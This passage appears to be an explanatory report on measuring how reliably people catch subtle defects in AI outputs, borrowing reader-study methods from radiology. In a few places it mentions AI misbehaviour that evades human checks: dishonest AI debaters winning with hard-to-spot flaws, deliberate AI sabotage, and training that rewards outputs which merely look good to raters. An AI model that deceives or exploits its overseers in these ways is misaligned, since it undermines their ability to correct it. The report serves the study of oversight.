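# Measuring How Reliably Humans Detect Subtle Defects in AI Outputs

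## What is being measured, and why the method comes from medical imaging

AI systems write programs, reports and plans, and a person often has to approve the result before anyone acts on it. Researchers can measure how often that person notices a mistake, much as they measure how often a radiologist notices a tumour. Researchers in diagnostic imaging have worked on this kind of problem since the 1940s. They usually run a multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study, in which several people judge the same set of cases and the analysis accounts for chance variation in both the people and the cases.

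In a hypothetical case, an analyst at a delivery company asks an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) for a program to calculate the refunds owed for late parcels. The program runs without an error and prints a tidy table with a total that looks about right. The analyst checks three rows by hand, finds them correct, and approves the program. But it skips every order that has no delivery date. Those are the parcels that never arrived, so the customers with the best claim to a refund get nothing.

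The analyst is the *overseer*, the person who judges whether an AI output is acceptable. The program is the *case*, the one output she has to judge. The skipping of orders is the *defect*, a flaw that makes the output wrong, unsafe or unfit for its purpose. The defect is *subtle* because nothing on the surface signals it. A crash would have been just as wrong but much less dangerous, because she would have noticed it. Over many cases, her *catch rate* is the share of defective cases she flags, and her *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound cases she flags by mistake.

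People do behave like this analyst. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose outputs were sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes silently defective. Participants were often highly confident while missing the silent defects. They ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, or they misread evidence of it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) similarly found that people reviewing a long step-by-step record of an agent's work missed small errors with large effects.

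### Where people judge AI outputs

*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) identifies a role for human judgement at every stage of the process that shapes a modern AI system, not only in approving it for use. People select training data, express preferences that the model learns from, audit finished systems and monitor them in use.

In outline, raters in the preference stage compare or score a model's outputs, and developers then train the model to produce more of what the raters liked. A missed defect is worse here than in the refund program, because the model is rewarded for the flawed answer. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) warns that errors of judgement made under time pressure end up in the trained system, which then gets better at looking good. People also judge outputs during evaluation, when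 a developer wants to know what a model can do or whether it misbehaves. A missed defect at that stage makes the model look safer than it is.

In most of these jobs, the overseer has good reason to expect a sound output. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the difficulty as judging the work of a system that is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time."

### What an accuracy figure hides

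Suppose reviewers are reported to be 80% accurate on 100 outputs, 20 of which are defective. One reviewer could reach that figure by approving everything unread, since 80 of the outputs are sound, but would have a catch rate of zero. Another could reach it by flagging all 20 defective outputs along with 20 sound ones, for a catch rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 25%.

Real results can be close to the first overseer's. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors among the verdicts of an AI system that rates teaching videos, then tested experts who were checking those verdicts. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct outputs. At those rates, accuracy on the batch of 100 would be about 81%, one point better than approving everything.

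"Catching" a defect also needs a careful definition, because an overseer who notices a defect but lets it through doesn't protect anyone. The experts in *EduPanel* signalled a catch by giving the AI's verdict a low agreement score, but they seldom changed their own ratings afterwards. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI output contained a planted error, and 17% where it was correct.

Accuracy also moves when the overseer's ability stays the same. Krupinski (2017), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis*, imagines a jungle guide who recognises 95% of poisonous frogs and wrongly suspects 20% of harmless ones. Where half the frogs are poisonous she is 88% accurate. Where a quarter are, she is 84% accurate, and her warnings are right 61% of the time instead of 83%. Her two underlying rates are identical in both jungles. (How people behave when defects become really rare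 is a further question, since the rates themselves may then shift.)

Overall accuracy can rise while people get worse on the questions that matter here, the ones the AI gets wrong. Shi and colleagues had committees of three raters answer safety-relevant questions, either alone or with an AI model that split each question into parts and suggested answers. Overall accuracy was 62.5% without help and 64.5% with it. On the questions that the model got wrong when working alone, committee accuracy was 36.2% without help and 21.8% with it. The records do not show that help was randomly assigned, so the comparison cannot prove that it caused the drop.

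The catch rate is also misleading on its own, since an overseer who flags everything scores 100%. It should be reported with the false-alarm rate, but both rates depend on how well a person can tell defective cases from sound ones (*discrimination*) and on how much suspicion the person needs before flagging a case (*threshold*). Signal detection theory separates the two, with tools such as the ROC curve and the measure d'.

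### How radiology came to test its readers

Reader research began with a study meant to test equipment. The number of chest X-rays had grown enormously during the Second World War, and the US Veterans Administration wanted to know which technique was best for finding tuberculosis. As Lysen recounts in *Errors and fallibility in radiology* (2023), a team compared hundreds of evaluations by five readers, but the results, published in 1947, could not show which technique was best because the readers disagreed too much. The study and a 1949 follow-up report by the radiologist Henry Garland showed that readers disagreed with one another in about 30% of cases and with their own earlier readings in about 20%.

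This shocked the profession, which, Krupinski writes, had presumed that all radiologists who looked at the same image saw the same features and reached the same diagnosis. Even when highly experienced radiologists read and reread a set of films, their readings varied as much as before.

Radiologists were probably no more error-prone than other doctors. Garland collected studies of similar errors in reading electrocardiograms and counting red blood cells. Radiologists' errors were easier to measure because any number of people can reread the same X-ray film. Many overseers can likewise review the same stored program written by an AI, though not the same live conversation with a model, because each person's questions change it.

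The mathematics comes from signal detection theory, which researchers developed in the early 1950s to evaluate radar operators who had to decide whether a mark on a screen was an enemy aircraft or noise. Lee Lusted, a radiologist with wartime radar experience who had volunteered as a reader in one of Garland's studies, brought the approach into medicine in the 1960s. It came with a change of attitude that Lysen calls "taming" error. If readers will always miss some disease and raise some false alarms, researchers can still chart how reducing one kind of mistake increases the other, and choose a tolerable balance.

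That still left the problem from 1947, that readers differ. Cases differ too: some fractures are obvious on an X-ray, and others are so faint that good radiologists miss them. Results from one gifted reader or 20 easy scans may therefore not hold for other readers or scans. The MRMC design addresses both problems by having many readers judge many cases. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* (Dendumrongsup, Plumb and colleagues, 2014) explains that the design is appealing because, once a radiologist has read 20 cases, researchers learn more by showing the same 20 to another radiologist than by showing the first one 20 more.

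In a small example from Krupinski, three expert radiologists and three trainees searched bone X-rays for subtle fractures on two different computer monitors. Each reader got a score for each monitor, and an analysis of variance tested whether the difference between the monitors was larger than the variation among readers and cases could explain. Regulators often require studies of this kind before they license a new imaging device. Such studies can be small. The median number of readers was six across the 51 studies that Dendumrongsup and colleagues reviewed.

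### Carrying the method over, and where it strains

Most of the parts have an obvious counterpart in the oversight of AI.

| Medical imaging | Oversight of AI | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist (the "reader") | Overseer | The analyst |
| Scan | Case: one AI output | The program |
| Disease | Defect | Orders without a delivery date drop out |
| Imaging modality, such as CT or ultrasound | *Oversight condition*: the way the checking is done | Reading the program alone, or with an AI assistant |
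| Biopsy or expert panel | *Reference standard*: the answer key that says which cases are defective, and where | Refunds worked out by hand for every order |

Applying the imaging method to AI oversight is still mostly a proposal. No full MRMC analysis of people overseeing general AI text or code seems to exist, and the large oversight studies are designed differently. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions, but they aimed for only three ratings per question in each condition and combined these into a vote. In 47 of the 51 imaging studies, every reader read every case in every condition, which lets an analyst separate the difficulty of a case from the skill of a reader.

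The most serious weakness of the analogy is that AI outputs adapt to their reviewers over the course of training, whereas scans do not adapt to their readers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that users prefer fluent, agreeable and confident outputs even when these make them less sceptical, so training on user preferences rewards more of the same. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) adds that if training removes the errors that reviewers notice, the remaining errors will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. It also predicts unfamiliar kinds of mistakes, such as an AI research agent naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so alerting the model under test. A human researcher is unlikely to do that, so a reviewer may not think to look for it. This is an argument about what training should do, and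 it does not include a measurement of how large the effect is.

Krupinski describes radiologists who move to Arizona, where a fungal infection called Valley Fever leaves white spots on the lungs that resemble cancer. At first they call nearly everything cancer, but after enough cases they can tell the two apart. The fungus stays the same while they learn, whereas the AI model an overseer checks may change. A catch rate measured on last year's model may not hold for a successor that the overseer's own ratings helped to train.

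A long output can also contain several defects of different kinds. Imaging has a mild form of this problem, since in 15 of the 51 studies one patient, organ or other unit could contain more than one abnormality. Researchers handled this by asking about the largest or most advanced abnormality, using the highest score, or scoring each lesion separately. It is hard to say which defect in a legal memo would be the "largest". Krupinski notes that a reader who reports a lesion without marking its location may have reacted to something harmless and missed the real one. Similarly, an overseer who rejects the refund program because of its clumsy variable names is right that the program is defective but has missed the actual defect.

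The answer key can also be uncertain. Among the 24 studies that based it on a single kind of finding, only five used tissue examined under a microscope, as in a biopsy, while 14 used other images. In the late 1940s, readers could not agree on which Welsh coal miners' X-rays showed black lung disease, although the miners' compensation depended on it. A 1967 radiology book quoted by Lysen called error "a wandering from the truth" and said that perhaps nobody knew what the truth was.

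This difficulty is much greater for AI outputs. The refund program is what Bowkis and colleagues call a *crisp* task, meaning that it has a right answer. On *fuzzy* tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, reasonable experts may disagree. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement is systematically wrong on some fuzzy tasks. An expert panel is a poor reference standard for those tasks because it may share the mistake of the overseers it is supposed to grade.

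### What the Alignment Project asks of cognitive science

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs a fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend. The fund's first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Applications are now closed, and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

AISI's *Cognitive Science*, the fund's research agenda for psychologists, starts from *systematic human error*. Raters have limited attention, biases and blind spots, and a model that learns from their judgements can learn these too. Random slips tend to cancel out over many ratings, but a shared bias does not. AISI considers a model that knows more about the task than its raters do, and it assumes that each output has a true quality that someone could in theory establish, which sets aside disputed cases.

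AISI asks whether more time to reflect improves ratings enough to make up for the smaller number of ratings that people then produce. The ideal is apparently to decide quickly on very hard cases as well as very easy ones, and AISI asks whether people do this with AI outputs. It also asks whether to combine several raters' judgements, whether to give confident raters more weight, and whether discussion beforehand helps. In radiology, research from 1950 onwards mostly found that a second, independent reading of each X-ray reduced errors, yet few services adopted the practice, perhaps because it nearly doubled the work. All of these questions compare oversight conditions, and an MRMC study suits them well because the same people judge comparable cases with more time or less, alone or in pairs.

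The wider aim is *scalable oversight*, which refers to methods that try to let people supervise AI systems on work they cannot easily judge unaided. An AI assistant might help the rater, or two strong models might argue opposite sides before a human judge, a method called debate. These methods are meant to reduce a hard judgement to easier ones that people can make reliably, but researchers have to test whether people actually do. In early trials of debate at OpenAI, dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language or with arguments whose flaws were too hard to find.

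AISI wants similar trials for auditors who look for deliberate sabotage by an AI system. These auditors may have to review work that is nearly all fine, often in code they have never seen.

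## Building the test set: planted defects, natural defects and the answer key

To score an overseer, researchers need a test set, which is a collection of sound and defective outputs with a reference standard, or answer key, showing which ones are defective. Researchers can create *planted defects* by altering sound outputs, or they can collect *natural defects*, which an AI system produced in ordinary use.

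*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) includes both planted and natural defects. Its five datasets contain long worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban (an invented language whose grammar a computer can check), with a little law.

| Dataset | Material | Source of the flaws | Who checked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 questions, mostly maths and science | GPT-4 corrupted solutions written by experts | The researchers, who revised the results by hand |
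| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 hard science questions | GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions, and experts reworked most of them | Experts, most with a PhD |
| Python650 | 648 programming problems | GPT-4 put a subtle bug into half of the programs | Automatic tests, then two programmers |
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical exam questions | GPT-4's own answers, mostly wrong | Two clinicians |
| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and Lojban | Two GPT models argued for both possible answers | Two or three experts, sentence by sentence |

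The first three sets contain planted flaws, and the medical answers contain natural ones. CELS falls in between because the models made their own mistakes but had instructions to defend the wrong answer half the time.

### Starting from sound outputs

The outputs should resemble what the overseers check at work, and someone has to be able to establish whether each is sound. It is easy to skimp on checking the supposedly sound ones, but if one contains an error that the test's builders missed, an overseer who finds it will be scored as having raised a false alarm.

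*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 150 templates, each of which generates engineering problems with worked solutions. Three language models screened the templates and passed 147 after some revisions. Human experts then solved an example from each template by hand, and a majority of them rejected 15 of those 147. The templates needed six rounds of review before every one had unanimous approval. Recchia and colleagues kept only 95 of the 187 expert solutions available for their TheoremQA set, partly because some contained mistakes or were too terse to verify.

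For *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment designs from 981 published machine-learning papers and had a language model plant one flaw in a copy of each design, which gave 1,858 pairs. The answer key is correct as long as the altered design is worse than the original, so the original doesn't have to be perfect. But the judge has to see both versions, whereas an overseer usually sees only one. Judging a single version seems to be harder, since the language models in the study were 4 to 19 percentage points less accurate when they scored each design by itself.

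### Planting a defect that someone could find

In the Ebadian procedure, a language model plans the flaw before editing the text, so that the edit changes the method and not just the style. A typical design is about 1,050 words long, and the edit changes 2% of them. Automated checks then reject the pair of original and edited designs if the same experiment would satisfy both, if a reader would need the original paper to see the flaw, or if clumsy wording reveals which version was edited.

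Studies that plant errors rarely establish that a reader could find them, according to Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 conference manuscripts and left the contradicting evidence in place. If a paper reports a speed-up of 2.25 times, for example, the abstract might now claim 2.5 times while the results section still gives 2.25. If the edit had changed both numbers, the paper would be consistent, and nobody could blame a reviewer for missing the error. (The reviewers in this study were two language models. They found 12% of the errors when they had no special instruction to look for them.)

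The refund program from the previous section passes this test. The analyst has the list of orders, so she could notice that the parcels without a delivery date are missing from the output.

### Is it really a defect, and does it matter?

Whoever plants a defect is poorly placed to judge whether it really is a defect, so Ebadian and colleagues asked people with graduate training in machine learning to check 210 pairs of designs in two stages. The reviewer first saw the two designs in random order, with the differences highlighted but no labels, and either chose the sounder one or marked the comparison as unclear. The reviewer then learned which design had been altered and what the intended flaw was, and rated the flaw valid, ambiguous or invalid. Starting blind is sensible because it is easy to agree that something is a flaw once someone has explained it.

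The reviewers rated 166 of the 210 flaws valid. The sample contained disproportionately many difficult pairs, and after correcting for that, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the whole benchmark is valid (95% interval: 81% to 91%). In most of the other cases, the reviewers agreed that the edit had changed the method but saw it as a legitimate alternative or a trade-off, not as clearly making the experiment worse. Only one person reviewed each pair, so the study cannot show how often two reviewers would agree.

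A real defect can also be unimportant. For *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) built a test set from 100 reports of CT scans. They used a language model to write three versions of each report, each with zero to seven errors that were meant to be clinically significant, meaning that they would change the patient's treatment or follow-up. Two radiologists, without knowing which errors were planned, then compared each version with the original report and logged every error they saw. They rated only 29% of the logged errors significant. More than half were hallucinations, defined here as findings that were not in the original report, and the radiologists rated 71% of those insignificant.

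Stray mistakes by the rewriting model don't explain this, because the radiologists logged only three errors in 32 readings of the versions with no planted errors. The plan was wrong about severity, and if the researchers had relied on it, they would have recorded a missed serious error whenever an overseer noticed a harmless extra finding and sensibly let it pass.

A researcher who wants a catch rate for serious defects also needs several experts to rate the severity of each defect, because experts can disagree about severity. Corbière and colleagues measured agreement between radiologists with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two people rank the reports identically and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. Tau was 0.69 for the total number of errors in a report but only 0.40 for the number of significant ones. Given this disagreement, the researcher should probably report the catch rate for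 all defects as well.

### Recording where the defect is

To find out whether a judge rejects a solution for the right reason, Recchia and colleagues asked the experts who revised the science solutions to make sure each had one clear first error, and recorded which step it was in. For the medical answers, clinicians described what was wrong.

This let them score separately whether a judge recognises that a solution is flawed and whether the judge identifies the flaw. A clinician working alone recognised 44% of the flawed medical answers and wrongly rejected 8% of the sound ones. Among the flawed answers that had an explanation to compare, the clinician's matched the reference in only 34%. That figure is rough because a language model decided what counted as a match.

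The programmers in the comparison group for Python650 recognised 98% of the buggy programs. Much of the difference may be because programs can be run. The programmers were also asked for a test case that the faulty program would fail.

*FindTheFlaws* mostly tested five language models from 2024 and early 2025, which are now well out of date. The models matched or beat single experts on most of the datasets, with Lojban the clear exception. GPT-4o was close to the best at classifying medical, mathematical and scientific solutions as flawed or not, but much worse at identifying the flaw. Recchia and colleagues did not test whether any scalable oversight method helps people find the flaws, but they intend the datasets for researchers who want to test this.

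### Giving each defect its own control

Even when an overseer flags the passage containing the defect, they may have been suspicious of it for other reasons. Keeping a sound version of each defective output, identical except for the defect, addresses this problem.

Gull and colleagues used such pairs to test language models as judges of engineering solutions. They took 120 clean solutions and planted one defect in each. Sixty of the defects changed a single digit, and the other 60 misstated a rule or formula but left every number correct. Each judge saw the planted step and, separately, the same step untouched. A catch counted only if the judge flagged the planted version and not the untouched one.

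One panel of models flagged the misstated rules no more often than it flagged the same steps untouched, so its flags were no evidence that it had detected the defects. Without the untouched steps as a control, every flag on a misstated rule would have counted as a catch. Under a different checking procedure, four models labelled at most about a third of the misstated rules as errors and raised no false alarms on the untouched steps.

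Researchers need to change this design before using it with people, because a person who judges one step may remember it when judging the other and look straight at the difference. A language model that judges the two separately has no such memory. Researchers can show the planted version to half of the overseers and the untouched version to the other half, or show each overseer both versions with a long gap between them. They should also treat both versions alike in every other respect. Corbière and colleagues had the language model rewrite the error-free reports too, and kept the style and length the same within each set of three, so that a radiologist could not spot an altered report by its prose.

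### Piloting for difficulty

The researchers in the Gull study also planted four defects, such as a wrong constant or a wrong sign, among the 30 templates that each human expert reviewed. All 15 experts rejected all four (60 of 60). They were solving examples by hand and knew that some items were planted. This is good evidence that the experts were paying attention, but these defects would be useless for comparing two ways of checking, since neither could score above 100%. Defects that everyone misses are just as uninformative. Researchers can find defects that only some people catch by running a pilot with people who won't take part in the main study.

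Many researchers use language models to select hard cases because it is cheaper. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a panel of models found easy, and Recchia and colleagues kept bugs that GPT-4 had failed to notice. However, cases that are hard for a model may not be hard for a person. Selecting for difficulty also selects for mistakes in the answer key, since some cases are hard because there is no clear flaw to find. Human reviewers rated only 66% of the planted flaws valid where three of the strongest models had all chosen the wrong design, compared with 93% where at least two of the models had been right.

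### Planted or natural defects

With planted defects, researchers know what is wrong and where, can keep the untouched version as a control, and can vary the number of errors as Corbière and colleagues did. They also choose the prevalence, the share of outputs that are defective.

Planted defects are less realistic than natural ones. They are limited to what their source can come up with, and in all of these studies that source was mostly a language model following instructions. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that their errors may differ from those a deceptive model would produce. Planting also won't necessarily reproduce the defects that survive training because people miss them.

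Natural defects are errors a model made on its own, but someone has to find them before they can be used in a test set. The clinicians who checked GPT-4's medical answers spent a median of 29 minutes on each question and could look things up online. Even so, in 97 of the 319 cases neither clinician chose the answer in the exam's official key. Recchia and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the question was too hard, the official key was wrong, or British and American practice differed.

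Experts' expectations can also influence the answer key. Partway through, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that GPT-4 did badly on these questions. One clinician, who reviewed all 319 answers, agreed with the official key on 46% of the questions before the warning and 58% afterwards. The agreement rate of the other clinicians, who shared the second reviews, did not change. The questions before and after the warning were different, so the warning may not have caused the increase, but it is still safer to give every expert the same information from the start.

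A study could use both planted and natural defects. Planted defects with matched controls are better for testing whether one oversight condition beats another. A smaller set of natural defects can then show whether the catch rate is similar on real mistakes. An expert can make a control for a natural defect by repairing it.

### What a faulty key does to the catch rate

Suppose that 100 of 200 outputs are defective. An overseer catches 60 of them and wrongly flags 10 of the 100 sound ones. Now suppose that the answer key has two different faults.

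In the first version, the key lists 20 of the 100 defective outputs as sound. Defects that the experts overlooked are likely to be subtle, so suppose the overseer caught only 4 of these 20, and 56 of the other 80. In the second version, the key includes all 100 real defects but also lists 20 sound outputs as defective. The overseer flagged 2 of those 20.

| Answer key | Measured catch rate | Measured false-alarm rate |
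|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 of 100 (60%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Omits 20 real defects | 56 of 80 (70%) | 14 of 120 (12%) |
| Contains 20 false defects | 62 of 120 (52%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

The overseer made the same decisions each time. When the key omits subtle defects, her catch rate looks higher than it is, and the four subtle defects she caught count as false alarms. When the key marks sound outputs as defective, her catch rate looks lower than it is because she correctly approved most of them.

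False defects in the answer key can also make an overseer's catch rate appear to fall as cases get harder. Suppose she catches 60% of real defects and flags 10% of sound outputs at every level of difficulty. If 93% of the listed defects are real, as in the easier pairs that Ebadian and colleagues had reviewed, her measured catch rate is about 57%. If 66% are real, as in the hardest group, it is 43%. A researcher might conclude that she struggles with subtle defects, even though only the accuracy of the key changed.

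Researchers usually drop the disputed cases. Recchia and colleagues left the 97 unresolved medical questions out of their main results, along with every CELS sentence that only one expert had objected to. This makes the remaining key more trustworthy but removes many of the cases that a real overseer would find hardest. Results are worth reporting both with and without the disputed cases.

### Estimating the defects that nobody found

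Dropping disputed cases does not address the defects that every expert overlooked. *Capture–recapture* gives a rough estimate of how many there are. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and checking what share of the next catch is marked.

Here, two reviewers search the same outputs independently. The first finds n1 defects, the second finds n2, and m defects appear on both lists. Suppose the second reviewer is as likely to find a defect that the first one found as any other. Then the share she finds of the first reviewer's defects should be about the same as the share she finds of all N defects:

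m / n1 ≈ n2 / N, and therefore N ≈ n1 × n2 / m.

If the first reviewer finds 30 defects, the second finds 24, and 18 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. Together they have found 36 different defects, so about four remain unfound. The same numbers give each reviewer's catch rate without an answer key. The second reviewer found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%, and the first found 18 of the second one's 24, or 75%.

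The estimate is too low when the reviewers share blind spots. Suppose there are 100 defects, half easy and half subtle, and two reviewers each catch 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the subtle ones. Each finds 40 easy and 10 subtle defects. On average their lists share 32 of the easy ones but only 2 of the subtle ones, so the formula gives 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74. Together they have found 66 different defects, so the estimate implies that about eight remain, when 34 actually do. A defect that neither reviewer can recognise doesn't affect any of the three numbers in the formula, so the estimate leaves it out. There are likely to be more such defects when the reviewers have the same training or use the same AI assistant.

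The estimate can also be too high. If the reviewers concentrate on different kinds of defect, or list things that are not defects, their lists overlap less and the formula gives a larger total.

Recchia and colleagues' counts allow a rough version of this calculation, which they did not make themselves. Two doctors reviewed 2,383 sentences from arguments about surgery. Both objected to 598 sentences, only one objected to another 479, and neither objected to the remaining 1,306, which the key therefore lists as correct. If every objection was right and the doctors' oversights were independent, the formula gives up to about 96 flawed sentences among those 1,306, or 7%. But the doctors could consult the same websites, and on five of the 55 questions one was allowed to see the other's conclusions. Their oversights were probably correlated, in which case the formula underestimates the number of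 flaws both doctors missed.

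## Scoring one overseer: catch rate, false alarms and threshold

Once the answer key is settled, every judgement has one of four outcomes. An overseer can flag a defective output (a hit) or pass it (a miss), and she can flag a sound output (a false alarm) or correctly pass it.

The experiment in *EduPanel* is a good worked example because its participants gave graded ratings rather than yes-or-no answers. The study's AI system watches a teaching video and scores it from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, with a reason for each score. Twelve people with teaching experience, from universities in Taiwan, first scored 12 videos by themselves. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from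 the original. They told participants that the AI could be wrong, but not that errors had been planted.

The researchers altered 34 scores and later discarded 8 of them, because the experts had no clear consensus or nobody could have spotted the error from the video alone. Of the remaining 26, 17 were too harsh and 9 too generous. The researchers compared these with 80 unaltered scores that were within one point of the answer key. With 12 experts, this gives 312 judgements of altered scores and 960 of unaltered ones. An agreement rating of 1 or 2 counted as a flag. The counts below are approximate because they come from the rounded rates of 44% and 10%.

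| | Planted error | Correct AI score |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (agreement 1 or 2) | 137 | 96 |
| Passed (agreement 3 to 5) | 175 | 864 |
| Total | 312 | 960 |

The experts caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. Unlike most overseers, they had already scored the same videos, so they could compare the AI's score with their own.

The answer key is a possible weakness, because a single researcher settled it after reading the AI's comments. But when the researchers repeated the analysis with four keys that did not use those comments, the experts' ability to tell planted errors from correct scores hardly changed.

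### Suspicion and the threshold

Signal detection theory assumes that each output arouses some suspicion in the overseer, and that she flags the output if her suspicion exceeds a threshold. Defective outputs arouse more suspicion on average than sound ones, but the distributions overlap because some sound programs look odd and a program with a subtle defect can look normal. If she lowers her threshold, she catches more defects and also flags more sound outputs.

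In the simplest version of the theory, both distributions are normal (bell-shaped) and equally wide. Two formulas then recover discrimination and threshold from the catch rate, H, and the false-alarm rate, F:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. d' is the distance, in standard deviations, between the averages of the two distributions. It is zero for an overseer who cannot tell defective outputs from sound ones. The criterion, c, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between the two averages. A positive c means she needs strong suspicion before she flags an output.

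For the experts in *EduPanel*, z(0.44) is −0.15 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d' is 1.13 and c is 0.72. The average planted error looked a little over one standard deviation more suspicious to them than the average correct score, but their threshold was so high that more than half of the planted errors fell below it.

The researchers chose the threshold, so these results don't show that the experts were too lenient. The experts never had to approve or reject anything. If the researchers had also counted a neutral rating of 3 as a flag, both rates would have been at least as high and c would probably have been lower, even with the same ratings from the experts. To measure an overseer's own threshold, a study has to ask her to make a decision.

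The formulas also fail when an overseer catches everything, because z(1) is infinite. In the 2026 study *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, one model recognised every AI-generated portrait it saw. Its d' was 5.50 without a proper correction and 3.41 with the usual one, which adds half a hit, half a miss, half a false alarm and half a correct rejection to the counts. With perfect or near-perfect scores, d' depends heavily on the correction, so a study needs enough cases, and hard enough ones, to avoid such scores.

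Studies also define hits differently. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit is accepting correct AI advice and a false alarm is accepting incorrect advice, so a false alarm in that study is a missed defect in the terms used here.

### From ratings to a ROC curve

A single pair of rates shows how an overseer performs at one threshold. If she rates her suspicion of each output, researchers can calculate what her rates would have been at several thresholds. Suppose that she rates 100 defective and 100 sound outputs from 1 (surely sound) to 5 (surely defective):

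| Rating | Defective outputs | Sound outputs | Catch rate if this rating or higher is a flag | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 2 | 20% | 2% |
| 4 | 25 | 8 | 45% | 10% |
| 3 | 25 | 20 | 70% | 30% |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 90% | 60% |
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 100% | 100% |

Plotting the catch rate against the false-alarm rate for each row gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Guessing gives a straight diagonal line, and a better overseer's curve bends towards the top left corner, where she would catch every defect without a false alarm. The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. Joining the points here with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.76.

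Hanley and McNeil showed in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* that this area equals the probability that a randomly chosen defective case arouses more suspicion than a randomly chosen sound one, counting ties as half. In the example, the defective output has the higher rating in about 68% of all possible pairs and the same rating in 17%. Adding half of the 17% to the 68% again gives about 76%.

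The AUC in *EduPanel* was 0.77 (95% interval 0.74 to 0.80). Under the equal-variance model, AUC = Φ(d' / √2), where Φ is the inverse of z, so a d' of 1.13 predicts an AUC of 0.79. The model therefore fits these ratings reasonably well. It fits less well when defects vary a lot in how obvious they are, because suspicion then varies more across defective outputs than across sound ones. In that case, d' changes with the threshold at which researchers calculate it, so a full ROC curve is safer.

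*The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* shows that AUC is an upper limit on accuracy at the best threshold when half of the cases are defective. On such a set, an overseer with an AUC of 0.79 and a d' of 1.13 can be right at most 71% of the time, not 79%.

### Equal discrimination, unequal catch rates

The table below shows three hypothetical overseers with the same d' as the *EduPanel* experts. Each reviews 100 outputs, 20 of them defective.

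| Overseer | c | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Defects missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to flag | 0.72 | 44% | 10% | 11 | 8 |
| Neutral | 0 | 71% | 29% | 6 | 23 |
| Quick to flag | −0.5 | 86% | 47% | 3 | 38 |

A manager who saw only the catch rates might send the reluctant overseer for training, although she can tell defective outputs from sound ones as well as her colleagues. Telling her to flag more outputs would immediately raise both her catch rate and her number of false alarms. To catch more defects without raising more false alarms, she would need to get better at distinguishing defective outputs from sound ones.

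How people check can also move the threshold. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present in each set. Some people worked alone. Others received a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Some of them got only the recommendation, some also got an explanation, and some also got tools for exploring other interpretations. Another group had the tools but no recommendation.

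Neither overall accuracy nor d' differed significantly between the groups. But people who received a recommendation needed less evidence to decide that a theme was present. Their c was 0.19 lower than that of people working alone if they saw only the recommendation, and 0.34 lower if they also saw an explanation. People who had tools but no recommendation had roughly the same threshold as people working alone. The baseline c was about 1.16. For someone with a d' of 1, lowering it by 0.34 would raise the hit rate from 25% to 37% and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 9%.

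The experiment is good evidence that an interface can change people's threshold without an obvious effect on their accuracy. It does not show whether recommendations make people miss more AI errors, because a hit meant spotting a real theme, whatever the AI had recommended. Each person also judged only ten puzzles in training and ten in the test, which is few for estimating d'.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a shift in the threshold for rejecting an AI's work. Their overseers were five language models, not people. An assistant recommended a restaurant that was supposed to meet several requirements, and the overseer read customer reviews, then accepted or rejected the recommendation. In one item, the user wanted an affordable French restaurant in Nashville, but the assistant chose an expensive one, and a reviewer complained about an $80 meal. Some recommendations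 came with a *procedural trace*, an account of the steps the assistant supposedly took to check its answer.

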